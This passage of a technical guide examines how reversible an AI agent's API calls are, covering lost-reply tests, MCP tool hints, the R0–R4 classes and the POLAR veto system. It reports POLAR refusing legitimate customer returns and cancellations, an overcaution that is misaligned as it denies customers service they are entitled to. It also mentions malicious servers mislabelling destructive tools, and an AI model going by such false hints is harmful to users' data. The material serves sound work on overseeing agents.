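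The reviewer can use the provider's documentation to choose starting states. For a cancel call, these might include an unpaid order, a paid order, a partly shipped order, and one with a return in progress. For `DELETE /customers/{id}`, the reviewer should try a customer with orders and one without. Five true-or-false conditions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the reviewer will probably have to test only the most common ones and make the agent's tool refuse or ask in the others.

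### Lost replies and repeated calls

A test on a reliable connection also misses the case where the service carries out a call but its reply never arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this by running each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost reply. An agent that repeats a call can reach the right final answer after charging a customer twice, so *UndoBench* checked the final state and also recorded each call's effects on the outside service.

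The main study used two small open models on 12 tasks, with 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where the normal run succeeded, they completed only 46.7% of the paired runs with a lost reply. Simply retrying after an error produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of the trials. Tests with commercial models also showed a gap between normal performance and recovery.

Labels that identify repeated requests, like PayPal's, prevented duplicates only where the server supported them. Sah and colleagues attached labels to every call that made a change, but only three tasks used endpoints that recognised them, and those three had no duplicates.

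The reply to a reversal call can also be lost. The study lists failures during compensation as a separate category but doesn't test them, so the reviewer has to add that case. The reviewer can, for example, issue a partial refund in the test account, discard the reply, and let the agent's tool recover. If the tool sends the refund again without a label, the customer may receive the money twice. The reviewer should count the refunds as well as check the order's status, because the status might be `refunded` whether the money was sent once or twice.

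### What a test environment cannot show

A payment provider's test mode usually moves no real money. A refund call in test mode may succeed immediately, so the test misses the delays and failed refunds described earlier. The test account may not show the provider's fee either. A small real payment and refund would show the fee, but not what happens to a customer whose bank declines the refund.

Test environments often hold back real email as well. If the reviewer can route messages to a mailbox they control, they can see whether cancelling an order sends a second email. They still won't learn how a customer would react to the second email, or whether the customer would have acted on the first.

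Other companies' systems are usually missing from the test account too. It may have none of the webhooks that book couriers and create invoices in the shop's live account, so cancelling a test order would not leave a courier booking or invoice behind, as it might in the live account. The reviewer can register a small program that records each webhook, which shows what the service sends but not what the courier's system would do with it.

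A tester can compare only what the service returns. Karlsson and colleagues make this point about closed-box tests in general, and Atlidakis and Godefroid could not see inside the Azure services they tested. A round-trip test would therefore miss any copies in the provider's logs and backups.

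## Turning endpoint evidence into a reversibility class

The reviewer now has notes on each of the shop's operations, covering reversal endpoints, time limits, fees and test results. The software that runs the agent can't interpret pages of notes just before a call, so the reviewer has to condense them into a form it can use. This could be a set of yes-or-no hints attached to each tool, a class on a five-step scale, or a score that a program calculates from hand-written relations between tools.

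### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client, the program that runs the agent, requests a list of them. If the shop wraps its API in an MCP server, the entry for `charge_customer` will contain the tool's name, usually a description, and the format of its inputs. It may also contain annotations, which describe how the tool behaves. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four hints that the standard has offered since March 2025:

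| Hint | Question | Answer if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they do more than add something? | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | yes |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations makes destructive changes, reaches outside systems and is unsafe to call twice. But many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. A client that uses annotations might skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

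The server's developer writes the hints, and the protocol has no way to check them. A malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The shop can rely on hints its own developer wrote, but not on hints from a downloaded server it has no reason to trust.

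Even accurate hints leave out what the reviewer has learned, because none of them covers whether anyone can take the effect back. `destructiveHint` comes closest, but it can point the wrong way:

- Sending a message only adds something, so an honest developer could set the hint to false, although no call can take the message back.
- Changing a newsletter setting overwrites the old value, so the developer would leave the hint at true, although an agent that saved the old value may be able to restore it exactly.
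- Charging a card adds a payment, so the hint could again be false. The developer has no hint for recording that a refund call exists, what the refund costs or when the chance to make one ends.

The hints therefore can't express compensation. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to tool annotations in the current revision of the standard, dated 28 July 2026. In March, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitive data.

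The shop could store its own classification in a tool's `_meta` field, which allows private entries with names such as `com.example/my-field`. An off-the-shelf client would ignore the entry, so this works only if the shop also controls the client. The March post also distinguishes hints from guarantees, and advises developers to use access controls or an isolated environment to prevent anything that must not happen.

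### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi classify each call by what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | act |
| R1, restorable | writing back the recorded pre-state | act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | a known further action with a limited cost and an acceptable result | ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
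| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | no action would be enough | never act without approval |

R1 is exact restoration, which requires a saved copy of the state before the action, authority to write it back and no outside observer. R3 also includes every change to access rights, credentials or a service's availability, even when someone could easily reverse it.

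Zhai and colleagues use a similar four-class scheme, without a separate class for recovery that needs a person. They class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4. A shop that combined labels from both schemes could end up with different email rules in its sales and support tools.

When a call has several effects, the worst one decides its class. The class can depend on the call's arguments. A tool starts with the class of its broadest possible effect, and written rules can lower the class for particular kinds of call. AWS's `DeleteSecret`, which can delete a secret with or without a recovery window, would start in R4, and a rule could lower the class for calls that request a window. Waghmare and Sufi want such rules to recognise a narrow, known form instead of only checking that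 nothing looks dangerous. A database query that begins with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading, can still run a function that changes data. Any call the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4.

An operator can also lower an action's class by saving the data as it was before the call. The software must confirm the save before the call runs, or the original class applies. A saved copy doesn't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure, because restoring the copy would reverse neither.

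Waghmare and Sufi also convert MCP hints into classes. Read-only tools become R0, and other tools become R4 if they reach outside systems. The remaining tools become R1 if they only add something or R3 if they are destructive. The next table applies both methods to the shop, on the assumption that payments, orders and messages reach outside systems and customer records don't.

| Operation | Class from the evidence | Main reason | Class from the hints |
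|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /orders` | R2 until the goods ship | the shop can cancel and accept a cancelled order in its records | R4 |
| `POST /orders/{id}/cancel` | R3 | the goods may sell out before anyone orders them again | R4 |
| `POST /payments` | R2 | a refund returns the money for a known fee | R4 |
| `POST /refunds` | R3 | the customer may have to agree to pay again | R4 |
| `POST /customers` | R2 | deleting the record leaves a used customer number | R1 |
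| `PATCH /customers/{id}` | R1 if the tool saved the old value, otherwise R3 | the agent can write the value back | R3 |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | R3 if the provider restores records on request, otherwise R4 | the agent can't restore the record itself | R3 |
| `POST /messages` | R4 | the customer may have read it | R4 |

The classes in the second column depend on judgments that another reviewer might not share. Someone worried about an overdraft might put payments in R3, for example. But the column still shows what the endpoint evidence adds. Under the hints, the client would ask about every payment, while R2 lets the shop set a budget for mistakes. If the shop accepts up to $20 a day in lost processing fees, it can absorb six mistaken $100 charges, each of which loses $3.20 in fees. Under the hints, the agent could also create customer records without asking, whatever it puts in them.

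### How well the classes held up

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They drafted the labels with AI assistance and describe them as draft judgments, so the counts don't show how often real calls are reversible.

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| R0 | 333 |
| R1 | 31 |
| R2 | 18 |
| R3 | 39 |
| R4 | 115 |

According to these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible. Only 49 are in the two classes where the agent itself might restore the previous state or offset the effect.

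They then compared the draft labels with the converted hints for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The converted hints were more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. All 13 tools with a draft label of R2 differed, because the conversion never produces R2.

Much of the overall agreement comes from tools that only read data. The hints agreed on 280 of the 303 tools with the draft label R0, but on only 83 of the 178 tools that change something.

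If a client asks for approval before using tools in class R2 or higher, relying on the hints instead of the labels would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add it for 41. Ten of those 20 tools have a read-only hint but are labeled R4. In such cases, the hint or the label may be wrong, or they may account for different effects, and the comparison can't show which. The study used the November 2025 revision of MCP, but the results probably also apply to the current one, since its list of changes doesn't mention the hints.

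Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools. An AI system proposed most of the ratings, and Sufi approved 139 of them in batches. Two tools went unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were higher (more cautious) and six were lower.

| Draft label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
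| R4 | 34 | 30 |

A review by one coauthor who saw the AI system's suggestions is weak evidence about which label is right. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong, since the AI system proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. The sample also deliberately includes every R1 and R2 tool, so 75 out of 148 doesn't estimate the match rate for the whole registry.

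Still, the disagreements were concentrated in the three middle classes, where reversal endpoints matter most. The draft and reviewed labels matched for only 17 of the 80 tools in those classes, but mostly matched for tools that have no effect or are irreversible. Sufi kept R1, which lets an agent act without asking, for only one of 31 tools, and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The reasons included different assumptions about who might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. The shop's reviewer should therefore write those assumptions beside each class, or a colleague may choose a different class from the same evidence.

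The classes also did little to reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, without running the agent again. The main policy requires approval for any call classed R2 or higher. Once the agent has read data, the policy also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

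In the 1,209 runs without an attack, this policy would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for asking before every write. Under the main policy, the client would have stopped to ask in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 under the simple rule. It would have asked in the 11 extra cases only because the policy treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data.

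Saving files before the agent added text to them would have removed only one request from the runs without an attack, because only one call in those runs qualified. A shop that wants fewer interruptions probably has to change its tools, not just label them, for instance by saving old values before each PATCH.

### Scoring a reversal with POLAR

A reversibility class doesn't show which calls would carry out the recovery. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lists and scores those calls. Before an agent makes a change, the system searches for a sequence of calls that would undo it. It refuses the agent's call if it finds no sequence or if the best one scores below 0.80.

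To make this possible, a person describes each tool that makes changes with relations of five kinds:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | another tool exactly undoes this one | *w* |
| `bounded_reversibility` | the same tool can undo its own effect while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| `compensates` | another tool offsets the effect but leaves a named loss | *w*(1 − loss) |
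| `irreversibly_consumes` | the tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| `external_side_effect` | the tool sends something outside or hands the matter to a person | 0 |

The weight *w* is above 0 and at most 1, and represents the person's confidence in the entry. The loss is at least 0 and less than 1. POLAR tests conditions against a current copy of the database records, not against the agent's account of what it did. A language model can draft relations for a new tool, but POLAR does not use a draft until a person approves it.

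If π is the sequence of reversal steps and φ(*u*) is the score of one step *u*, the score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in π

Suppose the shop's agent wants to place an order and charge the customer's card. The weights here are invented:

| Call to take back | Reversal | *w* | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /payments` | refund the payment | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836 |
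| `POST /orders` | cancel the order | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 |

The sequence scores min(0.836, 0.931) = 0.836, so POLAR allows both calls. Now suppose the agent also wants to send the customer a confirmation through `POST /messages`. That tool has the relation `external_side_effect`, so the score becomes

min(0, 0.836, 0.931) = 0

and POLAR refuses. If the agent submits its calls one at a time, only the message is refused.

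The result could be different if the shop's service emailed the confirmation itself whenever someone placed an order. Kang and colleagues have authors check a list of tool categories from the top, and the first match determines the relation. "Compensable" comes before "external side effect" in that list, so an author who followed it literally would label `POST /orders` as compensable and never record the email. The score would stay at 0.836, even though the customer would receive much the same message.

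Taking the minimum also means losses don't add up. Multiplying the two scores would give 0.836 × 0.931 ≈ 0.778, which is below the threshold. With the minimum, a plan with twenty slightly lossy steps scores the same as a plan with one. POLAR calculates a total loss, but only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

Whoever writes the relations largely decides the outcome by choosing the numbers. If that person had set the refund's loss at 0.20, the score would have been 0.76 and POLAR would have blocked the payment. The provider's documentation might list a 3.2% fee and a delay of up to ten business days, but it can't show how to combine them into one number.

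The decimals also suggest more precision than there is. The 979 approved plans that Kang and colleagues examined contained only four different scores: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. In practice, they served as labels for four kinds of entry.

### Results on τ²-bench

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They used six small or medium-sized models. For each model in each domain, they ran 50 tasks three times, which makes 150 runs, and repeated this with each of three safety systems and with none. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward compared with using no safety system:

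| Domain | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 cells. Four of the gains were in the airline domain, where the weaker models improved and the two strongest got worse. In retail, five of the six models did worse.

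Because technical errors ended some runs early, Kang and colleagues also compared only the attempts that finished both with and without POLAR. In this comparison, the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in four cells, three of them in the airline domain, and entirely below zero in four others, three of them in retail. The evidence that POLAR harms task performance is therefore about as strong as the evidence that it helps. The losses among the stronger models also give little reason to expect POLAR to help a current frontier model, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

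POLAR refused 1,745 calls in total. It refused 910 because it found no acceptable reversal, 833 because of an external side effect, and two because the search ran too deep. In retail, it mostly refused returns, exchanges and cancellations. With GPT-OSS 120B alone, it refused 150 attempts to return delivered goods. Customers are often entitled to return goods, and Kang and colleagues consider these refusals a plausible reason for the lower retail rewards.

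Another test raises doubts about the airline gains. Kang and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B on the airline tasks with parts of POLAR switched off. One version accepted only `inverse_of` relations, but the airline's list has none, because even booking the same flight again creates a new reservation number. That version therefore had no way to reverse any booking change and refused nearly all such changes.

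| Version | Change in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.080 | 0.013 to 0.147 |
| `inverse_of` only, close to refusing every change | +0.087 | 0.020 to 0.153 |

The small difference between the two gains means little, because the intervals overlap almost completely and each version had its own comparison runs. But the version with near-total refusal did at least as well as the full system. The gain may have come simply from stopping a weak agent from changing bookings, and the experiment gives no evidence that searching for a reversal added anything.

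Reward measures whether the agent completed its task, not whether POLAR prevented harm. Nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of correct refusals is unknown.

### Asking whether an acceptable reversal exists

Kang and colleagues propose replacing the question "is this action safe?" with "does an admissible inverse exist?", where "admissible" means that the reversal meets the system's written conditions. A program can answer the second question without calling a language model. In the same experiments, an alternative based on an earlier system, InferAct, normally called a model twice for each proposed change. POLAR's refusals also identify a particular relation or a missing reversal, so staff who think a refusal is wrong can find the entry and correct it. They couldn't do this if a language model returned only "irreversible".

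POLAR earned a higher average reward than InferAct for all six models in the airline domain, but a lower one for five of the six in retail. Kang and colleagues adapted InferAct for these tests and did not check whether their version matched the original's performance.

An entry that staff can inspect can still be wrong, and a single omission can let a harmful call through. Suppose the author records that a cancel call compensates for an order but forgets that placing the order also sends the customer's address to an outside supplier. POLAR would find the cancel call, give it a good score and approve the order. It doesn't run the reversal or simulate the full state after the agent's call, so it would not detect the omission. A round-trip test in a test account might also miss it. The author has to identify and record what else each call sets off, even when a reversal endpoint exists.

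Many of the returns would still be wrongly refused even if every entry were correct. A return may be hard to reverse, but the customer asked for it and the shop's policy may allow it. POLAR's veto decides whether an agent has permission to take an action based on whether the agent can undo it, though these are separate questions. Waghmare and Sufi's policy is more flexible because it lets a person explicitly authorise even an R4 call.

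POLAR has a mode that asks the user for consent instead of refusing. It checks the user's last three messages for words such as "yes" or "okay", so an "okay" about something else could count as approval for a return. Kang and colleagues withheld the mode's results because their saved records conflicted with their earlier figures.

The shop would be safer basing this decision on its own records. The refund tool could check that the order exists, that the goods have come back and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. If all three hold, the agent could issue the refund even though `POST /refunds` is in R3. Otherwise, the tool would refer the request to a member of staff.
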